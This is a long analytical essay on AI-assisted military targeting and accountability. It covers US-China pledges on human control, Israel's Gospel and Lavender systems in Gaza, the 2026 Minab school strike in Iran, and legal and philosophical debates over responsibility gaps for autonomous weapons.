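American law has a similar commitment. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 includes a statement of US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. The act attaches no penalty for breaching this policy. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 also contains a nuclear clause.

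Governments had still not turned these assurances into formal international commitments by November 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally renounced one. Older nuclear restraints have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

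The United States and China continued their talks when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. In their accounts of the meeting, China affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", and the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes these as voluntary ways to build confidence, with no means of enforcement or verification.

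Donald Trump and Xi apparently went further when they met in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a single drone strike, but the second might not. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. It would also be hard to check, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has but not whether the people inside them still make the decisions.

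A promise to keep people in charge may not help much if they have too little time to think. American and Chinese experts warned in September that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). The two countries' new incident channel could help in such a case, because one government could ask the other what had happened. But when they announced it, they hadn't made clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

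## What happened when AI-generated targets met human approval in Gaza and Iran?

Software helped to produce targets in Gaza and Iran, and Israeli and American officers had to approve the strikes. Both wars therefore had the human check that governments usually promise, but many civilians still died. In Gaza, the rules allowed each strike to endanger many civilians, and officers reportedly spent seconds reviewing each name. In Iran, an American missile hit a primary school that a military database still listed as a military site.

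### How did Israel use the Gospel and Lavender?

The Gospel and Lavender are Israeli decision-support systems. The Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender marks people. The Guardian's *'The Gospel'* (Davies, McKernan and Sabbagh, 2023) quotes Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, who said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said the machine it activated in the 2021 war produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. In its own description of the Gospel, also quoted in the article, the military refers to "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace" and says that an analyst compares each recommendation with their own assessment.

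Most public information about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to Yuval Abraham (2024) for *'Lavender'*, an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. By their account, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It looked for features that known militants shared, such as membership of certain WhatsApp groups or frequent changes of phone. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

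About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found that about 90% belonged to people affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. This check could catch some errors, but it would miss one that officers also described, in which a militant had passed his phone to his son or another man.

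Ten officers working eight-hour shifts could review 37,000 names in less than three days at 20 seconds per name, but would need about 77 days at ten minutes per name.

If a tenth of the names were wrong, Lavender marked about 3,700 people by mistake. The officers also said that commanders moved the cut-off score, and a sample taken at one cut-off is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one. Suppose 1,000 people score above the original cut-off and 900 of them are militants. If a lower cut-off adds 500 people, of whom 300 are militants, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, although the software hasn't changed.

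The label "Hamas operative" was also loose. One source told Abraham that the training data counted some civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. If the people who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have marked a civil defence worker identified as an operative as a correct result.

The Israeli military disputes much of this account. In a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024, it said it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. Some units could have ignored those directives, so the statement and the officers' accounts don't entirely contradict each other. Outsiders would need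 the targeting logs to find out how often analysts rejected a name.

### How many civilians could a strike endanger?

Israel loosened its limits on civilian casualties on the first day of the war. According to The New York Times' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives each. The order also allowed strikes on thousands of low-ranking militants and minor sites that Israel had not prioritised in earlier wars.

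| Period and target | Civilians whom one strike could endanger |
|---|---|
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none, sometimes up to 5, rarely 10 or more |
| From 7 October 2023, including low-ranking militants | Up to 20, on a mid-ranking officer's authority |
| From 7 October 2023, a few strikes on Hamas leaders | More than 100, with senior commanders' approval |
| From November 2023, low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat | Half the October limit |

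Abraham's sources gave similar figures, saying the army had at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant marked by Lavender. They said that in earlier wars it had accepted none for someone of that rank.

Israel also briefly capped the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger. An order of 8 October set the limit at 500 a day across Gaza, but the military removed it two days later. After that, the number of strikes depended mainly on how many targets the military could find and how many bombs it could drop.

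The estimates behind the limits were also weak. The New York Times found that officers often relied on a crude model based on phone use in the wider neighbourhood, rather than watching the specific building as they had commonly done in earlier campaigns. They sometimes struck hours after they had last located the target. A strike with an estimate within the limit of 20 could therefore kill many more people, or kill a family after the militant had left.

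The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its methods had consistently complied with the law.

### How much was the software and how much was the limits?

The dates help a little to separate the effect of the looser limits on civilian deaths from that of AI targeting. The limits took effect on 7 October, about two weeks before the army gave general approval to Lavender's lists, so Lavender can't explain the decision to accept more civilian deaths. But the Gospel was already in use, and the military used up much of its list of vetted targets within days. Without new targets, it would have had fewer chances to apply the new limits.

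The effects of having more targets and looser limits on civilian deaths multiply. If software produces ten times as many targets and new rules allow four times as many civilian deaths per strike, the total number of civilian deaths permitted rises fortyfold. Under the old rules, many of the names Lavender produced would have been of little use for air strikes on homes, because bombing a junior militant asleep beside his family would usually have exceeded a limit of zero civilian deaths.

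Stricter limits on bystander deaths would have saved more lives than better software. Suppose the army carries out 100 strikes on people marked by Lavender, 10 of them on the wrong person, and each strike kills the permitted 20 bystanders. If engineers raised the accuracy from 90% to 99% and the army cancelled the nine strikes on people no longer wrongly marked, 189 fewer people would die, including the nine men themselves. Halving the limit to 10 bystanders per strike would save 1,000. Real strikes often killed fewer people than the limit allowed and sometimes more, but the comparison holds as long as most of the dead are bystanders.

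A longer review of each name would have caught some of the wrong targets and slowed the campaign. But an officer could have spent an hour confirming that a man was a junior militant and still approved a strike that endangered 20 of the man's neighbours. Israeli personnel in a later experiment showed no automation bias, but even without that bias, an officer would have had too little time to check the name and an order that permitted the neighbours' deaths.

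Requiring a more senior officer's approval might have limited strikes more, at least those on low-ranking targets. A general can't personally approve hundreds of strikes a day, so the army would have had to choose which ones mattered. The requirement would have had less effect if the general had delegated the task or approved the list in bulk.

American experience raises the same difficulty. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early experiments with Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. But Maven began in 2017, the same year Donald Trump gave commanders more freedom to strike outside conventional war zones. The increase therefore doesn't show how Maven would have affected civilian harm under the older rules.

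### What happened at the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the American campaign Operation Epic Fury, a missile destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, southern Iran. Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, reports at least 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, attributes that figure to Minab's prosecutor and reports a separate count by independent investigators of 157 deaths, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent.

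The school stood on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. The school building had once belonged to the base. The New York Times (2026) reports that a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

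The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the American military develop targets, nevertheless labelled the building a military target in the data it sent to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war. When the newspaper published its account in March, investigators didn't yet fully understand how the old data had reached Central Command. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the probable cause.

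The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, later reported that there had been a chance to correct the label. An analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but the people preparing targets missed the analyst's note, and the relevant computer systems weren't connected to each other.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out the strike and had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the mission concluded that the United States had not sufficiently verified the intelligence it acted on, which placed a senior Iranian commander at the site. The mission found no evidence that the school had been used for military purposes. It judged that the failure to update the intelligence went beyond negligence, because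 the attackers knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object.

The reports of a commander and of an outdated label could both be true. Planners might have believed that the commander was somewhere in the compound and relied on the old label to decide which buildings belonged to it. But the United States did not respond to the mission's requests for information and meetings, according to Lotz (2026) in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the legal reasoning behind the mission's war crime finding, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict.

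The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike the same day on a sports centre in Lamerd. Central Command denies carrying out that attack.

### What has the Pentagon said?

The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation by late September. Preliminary results in March pointed to American responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, and in June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose". Neither statement explains how the school became a target.

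An officer from outside Central Command began an investigation in March, and Central Command received the findings in April. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said the later delay was needed to examine the events further, since the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In July, CNN reported that the military had put off a related review of the intelligence, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings that month (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

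This secrecy makes the strike's approval hard to judge. The public doesn't know who had the authority to approve the strike, what that person saw, or how many civilians analysts expected it to harm.

### Did AI choose the school?

No public evidence shows that AI chose the school, but the United States did use AI in the campaign. Cooper confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data, according to Amnesty International. The main targeting program was the Maven Smart System. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that staff can plan a strike in Maven by clicking, dragging and dropping, and finish in minutes what used to take hours or days.

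Reports differ on what the language model inside Maven did. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to the company told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude was used extensively in Iran but did not draw up target lists. The company has an interest in that answer. Even if Claude did suggest 1,000 targets, nobody has shown that the school was one of them, and the building had been labelled as military years earlier.

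Semafor's sources blame people for the error. They say people working from old information could easily have mistaken the whole area for a military site unless they compared new satellite pictures with earlier ones. The military had software that can make that comparison in great detail and might have exposed the error, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for the comparison.

AI could still have contributed by speeding up the work. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but turned it into operational decisions faster and left fewer opportunities to verify it. The pace of the campaign makes this plausible. The Pentagon claimed 5,000 targets in the first ten days, and Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count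 of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days. To show that speed caused this error, investigators would have to establish that somebody skipped a check for lack of time, because an unhurried planner who trusted the same label could have made the same mistake.

Congress heard a broader version of this concern on 16 September, the day before the UN mission announced its findings. Oliverio reports that witnesses told lawmakers human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI does more of the work of identifying and recommending targets, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene. Their warning extended beyond weapons that select and attack targets themselves. Their testimony supports closer scrutiny of programs like Maven, but it doesn't establish what Maven did in Minab.

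### Did looser American rules contribute?

The rules of engagement for the campaign are not public, but on 2 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement" (Savage, *Pete Hegseth boasts of 'maximum' engagement from US in Iran*). After more facts about the school emerged, he put more emphasis on precautions to protect civilians.

Hegseth could waive stricter standards that earlier leaders had added, but not the duty to verify targets, which Savage notes is also in the Pentagon's law-of-war manual. It is unclear how much checking Hegseth's rules required beyond that legal minimum.

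He had also cut the staff who might have done some of that checking. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025, the year Hegseth loosened the rules on approving strikes, the administration also ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the following year. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one.

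These cuts made an error like the one at Minab more likely to go uncorrected until the strike, but they don't explain how it began. The label had been wrong since the middle of the previous decade, under several administrations, including the one that set up the civilian-harm programme. A full team might have found the school while mapping the area around the base. But with 500 targets a day, ten people would have had to examine 50 each, so they would probably have concentrated on places where civilians were most likely to be.

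### What would have saved the school?

A stricter confidence threshold would probably have made little difference. If a program calculates its confidence from a database that labels a building as military, the building can pass a threshold of 95% or 99%. The threshold would have helped only if confidence fell as the information aged, so that a label nobody had checked for ten years counted for much less than one from last month.

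Approval by someone more senior has the same weakness. A general or a minister with the same file would also have seen the site labelled a military target, and the wrong label may have kept the casualty estimate too low to require their approval. Senior approval could have saved the children if the approver had asked for a recent picture, or if having to brief someone senior had led the staff to recheck the target.

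Reviewing the individual strike could have caught the error, but only if the reviewer used current information, because even a long review of the target file might have revealed nothing wrong. Amnesty notes that media and other organisations quickly verified after the attack that the school was separate from the base. Just Security's *The Dangers of Hegseth's "Warfighter" Ethos* (2026) adds that maps clearly labelled the school and that the sports field was visible from space. An analyst who spent a few minutes with a map and a current image would have had good reason to stop the strike.

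The military could also have made this check before the war, because the school was a fixed building that had been open for years. If each check took an hour, a day's list of 500 targets would need about 63 analysts working eight-hour shifts, but fixed sites can be checked over months, and analysts could start with those next to homes, schools or clinics.

The most direct remedy was a better database. If the analyst's note had reached the official record, the building would have lost its military label and, as a known school, would normally have gone on the no-strike list. This correction would have worked whether Maven, Claude or a person working without AI prepared the strike.

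Some of these changes have now happened. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The program can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises an attack. Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself and that commanders still decide whether to strike.

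Maven also can't correct the military's official databases. If it flags a school and nobody updates the record, the next planner may receive the old label again. The Pentagon could prevent this by making target records expire. A building would drop off the list if no analyst had checked it against recent images within a set period, and a commander who wanted to strike it would first have to get it checked.

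## Who is responsible when the decisive choice was made in advance?

Somebody may have made the decisive mistake at Minab years before the missile strike, but the Pentagon has kept most of the facts secret. A hypothetical case makes it easier to trace who could have prevented such a strike.

An army has a drone that hunts rocket launchers by itself, and senior officials have approved it. Within a set area and a two-hour period, it may attack any vehicle that its software rates as at least 95% likely to be a launcher. It may not attack schools marked on its map, but it may attack vehicles parked near them. A lorry loaded with steel pipes stops outside a village school. The software rates the lorry as 96% likely to be a launcher and the drone attacks it. The explosion destroys the school and kills the children inside. The drone stayed within its limits, and everyone followed the rules.

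| Person | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | In tests, 2% of the drone's attacks hit the wrong vehicle | Kept the drone out of inhabited areas |
| Officer who set the threshold | The 95% figure was meant for open country | Required a higher score near buildings |
| Engineer | The training pictures showed very few lorries with long loads | Collected more pictures |
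| Tester | The test range had no civilian traffic | Tested the drone beside a busy road |
| Procurement officer | The contract set an average accuracy and didn't mention villages | Made the company prove accuracy in villages |
| Commander | There was a school in the area | Closed the streets around it to attacks |
| Operator | The drone had approval, and would lose radio contact after launch | Refused to launch, but had no apparent reason to |

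The engineer had reason to suspect that the drone might mistake a loaded lorry for a launcher, and the commander knew it would fly near a school, but nobody knew both. Müller and colleagues call the people who should connect developers with users "integrators", and point out that academic and public debate often neglects them. They write that people commonly blame failures on either "design faults" or "user error". Neither label fits well here, because the weakness in the design would have been harmless in an empty desert, and the commander had no reason to think an approved drone was unsafe near a school.

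### Can there be nobody to blame?

Some philosophers would call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible because no one sufficiently controlled or foresaw what the machine did. Matthias (2004) introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap*. People normally blame a machine's maker or operator for what it does. But if a machine learns, neither can predict its behaviour, and Matthias thought it unfair to blame people for what they could not predict. He argued that society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

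In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to war. He asked whom to hold responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would normally be a war crime. He thought it unfair to blame the designers, who built the weapon to make its own choices, or the commander who sent it, who couldn't control those choices. He also argued that the weapon itself couldn't be meaningfully punished. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

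Both arguments depend on what a person has to foresee. Nobody could have predicted an attack on this particular lorry, but the minister had seen a 2% error rate, and anyone who authorised 500 attacks at that rate should have expected about ten to hit the wrong vehicle. Matthias's argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning after its makers hand it over. If the drone's software doesn't change after delivery, testers can look for its faults before anyone uses it, and may be to blame for not looking hard enough.

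Even if nobody is to blame, other kinds of responsibility may remain. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In the school's case, these gaps concern, in order, whether anyone deserves blame, whether anyone can explain what they did, whether officials answer to the public, and whether people accept a duty to prevent the next strike. An army can close the last three gaps even if nobody deserves blame.

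### Is the gap real, and is it new?

Sparrow's critics give three main replies. One is that the people in the chain share the responsibility. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military hierarchy already divides responsibility among its members, and that this solves Sparrow's problem. A general can't predict everything a platoon will do, but is still responsible for where it goes and what orders it receives. The minister, the tester and the commander would each be responsible for their own choice about the drone, even though none of them chose the lorry.

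A second reply is that the army itself is responsible, as a group agent. The army held both crucial facts, although no single member held both. *Higher-Order Responsibility* describes how a group can also make a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose three officials must decide whether the drone is accurate enough and whether its display is clear enough, and each thinks the drone should pass only if both are true.

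| | Accurate enough? | Display clear enough? | Should it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second official | Yes | No | No |
| Third official | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the officials vote on each question separately, the drone passes even though two of the three think it should fail, and it is hard to blame either of them for the approval. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that only a dictatorship, in which one person determines the result, can avoid both this kind of gap and the splitting of responsibility among several people. The American senior review avoids this gap by requiring all three officials to approve the weapon. Anyone who thinks it should fail can stop it, so each of them is responsible for letting it through.

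An army can pay compensation, change its procedures and lose permission to use a weapon, although it can't be imprisoned and taxpayers would pay any fine. Some countries already treat companies similarly. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, notes that one justification for holding organisations criminally liable is that people organised them badly. That justification would apply to an army in which an engineer's doubts never reach a commander.

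The third reply is that the gap isn't new. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller compares the mistakes of autonomous weapons with those of soldiers. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a response to Heller, explains that an accident isn't a war crime if the people involved had neither intent nor knowledge. A pilot who honestly mistook the lorry for a launcher would usually escape conviction too.

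Heller's comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks every wrongful death in war leads to a trial, but it doesn't show that the two cases are equally serious. Investigators can question the pilot about what they saw, and other pilots won't all make the same mistake, the way other drones will. The people who can correct the drone's software may work in an office far from the war, and they will have no reason to fix it unless somebody tells them about the school.

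### Does Santoro's scheme reach everyone who made a choice?

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Santoro also considers a bombed school and asks whether a procurement officer, an engineer or a senior leader could be responsible for the bombing. He answers that everyone in the chain is accountable, but to different degrees. Armed forces already distinguish between mistake, negligence and intentional wrongdoing when a soldier kills civilians, and he wants to extend these distinctions to the people who design, buy, test and deploy AI systems.

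If the engineer followed the company's procedures and nobody had thought about lorries carrying pipes, that is an honest mistake. If the engineer skipped a required check to meet a deadline, that is negligence. If the engineer knew that the drone attacked such lorries and hid the results, that is intentional wrongdoing. Likewise, a procurement officer who studied the test report before signing is less to blame than one who never opened it.

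The scheme is fair, but it depends heavily on the quality of the procedures. An engineer who follows a bad procedure in good faith has made only a mistake, so the blame should move to whoever wrote the procedure or failed to correct it. In the school case, everyone in the table might reasonably say they had followed the rules. Santoro's scheme would then give them all the lowest degree of responsibility, and the families would still have no one to hold to account for the combination of their actions.

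Some people are also much easier to hold responsible than others. A commander or a uniformed tester can face a court martial, but military discipline doesn't normally extend to a company's engineer in another city. The engineer may also have changed jobs by the time the drone fails. Santoro says the necessary legal frameworks already exist in military justice and the law of armed conflict, but neither was designed mainly for civilians who work on weapons in peacetime.

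Gaeta explains that a war crime must be connected to an armed conflict, but programmers usually finish their work before the conflict in which the weapon is used. Another legal scholar, Marta Bo, thinks programmers could still be liable if they were able to foresee the risk of a crime, because their choices continue to shape the weapon after launch. Gaeta also raises the possibility of turning the state's duty to review new weapons into a duty on the individuals who develop and buy them, but treats the idea as one lawyers have yet to explore.

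International law is even weaker for companies. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by GC REAIM, an expert commission that the Dutch government launched, says that international law imposes no direct liability on them. A government that wanted Santoro's scheme to cover the engineer would therefore have to write it into national law or the company's contract. The contract could require the company to disclose known weaknesses, keep its design records for as long as the drone is in service, and pay a penalty if it hides a fault.

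### Can a commander be guilty of what software did?

Command responsibility makes commanders legally liable for certain crimes by their subordinates. It looks like a natural way to fill the gap because it already applies to people who didn't fire. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) sets out the three elements in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. There must be a superior and a subordinate, the superior must have known or should have known of the crimes, and the superior must have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

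Lawyers disagree about whether an autonomous weapon can count as a commander's subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that a commander's control over such a weapon resembles control over soldiers, since the commander can direct, restrict or withdraw it. They think the subordinate's part in a crime is met if the weapon carried out the physical act, such as attacking civilians, even though a machine can't have a guilty mind.

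Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects treating weapons as subordinates under the doctrine of command responsibility, for three reasons. First, commanders direct and withdraw every kind of weapon, including rifles, which nobody considers subordinates. Second, a commander must be able to punish subordinates or refer their cases to the authorities, which is impossible with a drone. Third, the doctrine makes a superior liable for someone else's crime, so there must be a complete crime, including the mental element. Spadaro's position is more convincing, because if weapons counted as subordinates, a commander could be guilty on the basis of a crime that nobody committed.

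The doctrine still applies between people. If an operator deliberately sent the drone against the school and the commander did nothing, the commander could be liable. But the operator in the invented case did not intend to attack a school. Gaeta argues that the user of an autonomous weapon performs the act of attacking, even when the weapon selects the wrong target, so the obstacle to a conviction is the user's state of mind. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and its appeals judges have read this to require virtual certainty about future events. The operator did not meet that standard, so there is no crime for which the commander could share liability.

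Proving what a commander should have known is also difficult. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for cyber weapons. A prosecutor might argue that a commander who knew what a system could do should have known what it would do. But in the *Blaškić* case, appeals judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard and held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The Rome Statute is broader for military commanders, who can be liable for crimes they "should have known" about. A civilian superior, such as the minister, must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

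These tests are hard to apply to statistical knowledge. If 2% of attacks hit the wrong vehicle, a minister who authorises 500 independent attacks can be practically sure that innocent people will be attacked. Yet a court examining the attack on the lorry would see only a 2% risk. People who make decisions in advance often know the error rate but not who the victims will be, and criminal law mostly deals with particular attacks.

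Spadaro argues that a first malfunction may not be a war crime, but it puts the operator and commander on notice. If the commander learns why the school was hit and sends the same drone to a similar village the next day, both may bear much greater responsibility. To avoid liability, the commander might have to stop using the drone until engineers fixed it. The outcome could still depend on the court. According to Gaeta, the Yugoslavia tribunal seems to have accepted recklessness about whether the people under attack were civilians, whereas the International Criminal Court's rules require intent on that point as well.

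A commander also has duties before anything goes wrong. Spadaro would require operators to learn how the system can malfunction and how to switch it off, and commanders to understand it well enough to judge whether its use is lawful. These are duties between people, so they don't depend on treating the drone as a soldier.

### Can a state be responsible when nobody is guilty?

In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) concludes that no individual is directly liable for a violation if nobody intended it or acted recklessly. Crootof proposes making the state responsible instead. Much of the law needed for this already exists.

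Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's own conduct, and its armed forces are organs. Gaeta argues that the state therefore carried out the attack on the lorry, whatever weapon the army used. The families would not have to prove which of the seven people caused it.

Boutin argues that if nobody can intervene after a fully autonomous weapon is launched, the connection between human conduct and the breach is too weak to rely on, and lawyers should instead treat the weapon as acting under the state's direction or control. Gaeta replies that the law attributes an act to a state by a legal rule and doesn't require proof that a person caused the breach. Malik and colleagues add that Boutin's approach could make state responsibility harder to establish, because the rule on direction and control was written for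 groups outside the state. Its test is strict, and even financing, equipping and helping to plan a group's operations may not be enough to make the state responsible.

Even if the state carried out the attack, the attack may have been lawful. Some lawyers think the rules on targeting implicitly allow honest and reasonable mistakes. Gaeta disagrees, at least for rules such as the ban on attacking civilians. If such mistakes are allowed, whether the attack was lawful may depend on whose knowledge counts. The commander's mistake about the lorry looks reasonable, but the army's looks less reasonable if the engineer's doubts count as part of what the army knew.

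A state that breaks the rules may also have to pay. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable for compensation "if the case demands". The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it has joined the 1907 Hague Convention, which contains an almost identical rule. Neither treaty created a court where the families could claim compensation. The families may also struggle to prove a violation, since much of the evidence is militarily sensitive.

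State responsibility therefore covers the school case better than criminal law does, but it puts little direct pressure on the people who made the choices. For example, a payment from the treasury doesn't require the engineer to collect more pictures.

### What does institutional responsibility require?

*Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the states party to the UN convention on conventional weapons affirmed that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapon systems, because accountability can't pass to a machine. Applying this principle takes a good deal of administrative work, most of it before a strike.

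Each important choice needs a named owner. GC REAIM calls on armed forces to map who is responsible for what throughout a system's life, and under JSP 936 Britain's main defence organisations already have named senior officers for AI. For the drone, one officer would sign for the 95% threshold and another for the decision to use the drone near villages. Each owner must have the authority to refuse and enough time and staff to check, because otherwise naming them only determines who will be blamed.

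Owners should also record their reasons. If the threshold officer had written "95%, for open country only", anyone planning to fly over a village would have seen the problem. The engineer's note about lorries should go in the same file, in words a commander can understand. Somebody has to be responsible for passing it on, a job Müller and colleagues give to integrators.

GC REAIM also recommends keeping logs of the model's settings, training and test data, software updates, outputs and the points where people could intervene. With these logs, investigators could recover the picture of the lorry and its score of 96% after the strike, then run the same software on other loaded lorries. Without them, the company and the commander could blame each other, and nobody could show who was right.

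An article on The Cove proposes similar records for targeting software. In its example, an Australian commander has ninety seconds to decide on a recommendation from an ally's software, which the commander didn't build and can't fully audit. Staff would say aloud the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and the commander would acknowledge each before approving the strike. Strikes above a set level of risk would need a second person's approval. A review after each strike would record the model, the score and the checks, and a higher headquarters would combine these reviews. Saying a score aloud doesn't make it accurate, but the combined reviews could show that one model keeps making the same mistake.

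Armed forces need reports of near misses too. Suppose the drone had locked on to a similar lorry a week earlier but ran out of time before it could attack. Nobody was hurt, so a busy unit might not mention it, yet a report could have saved the school. GC REAIM recommends reporting malfunctions and unusual behaviour as they happen and afterwards. It also wants the military to respond to unexpected results by investigating whether people used the system as intended and reconsidering whether to keep using it.

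Spadaro's point about notice implies that a report warning a commander of a fault also makes the commander easier to prosecute if the fault happens again, so some may prefer not to receive one. The "should have known" standard partly discourages this among military commanders, but ministers face a more forgiving test. Armies could deal with the problem by automatically sending the logs to an office outside the unit and by punishing people more severely for hiding a fault than for reporting one.

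That office also needs the power to withdraw the drone quickly. Suppose the army has 200 drones with the same software, each flies once a day, and one flight in 400 ends in an attack on a harmless lorry. The fleet would make such a mistake about once every two days. If an investigation took a month and nobody grounded the drones in the meantime, there could be another 15. The office should therefore be able to stop the flights before investigators establish who was at fault.

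After a mistaken drone strike, the government should compensate victims' families without waiting to establish who was responsible. The families need help whether the error came from the training data or the map. But compensation can't replace an investigation, because if a payment ends the inquiry, a government may find it cheaper to keep paying than to fix the drone.

### Does sharing responsibility let everyone escape?

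*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous AI "may become so diffuse as to lose its bite". The idea comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. If seven people could be held responsible for a decision, for example, each could blame the other six.

Part of the answer is that several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. If two guards both leave a gate unlocked, each is fully responsible for the open gate. Similarly, the tester's failure to look for ordinary traffic is just as serious even if the procurement officer also failed to ask about it.

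The objection is stronger as a prediction about behaviour. Suppose one careful reviewer would find half of a weapon's dangerous faults. Three equally careful reviewers, working independently, would find about 88%. But if each relaxes because two others are checking, and finds only 20%, the three together will find about 49%, slightly fewer than the one careful reviewer. Sanders described this danger, and adding a fourth reviewer may not remove it.

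Giving the reviewers different jobs would help. One could be responsible for testing the drone against civilian traffic, another for checking that its planned use matches the tests, and a third for its display. A specific person would then be responsible for a missed fault. Superiors would still have to check that the jobs cover everything, because the school was lost in a gap between two jobs.

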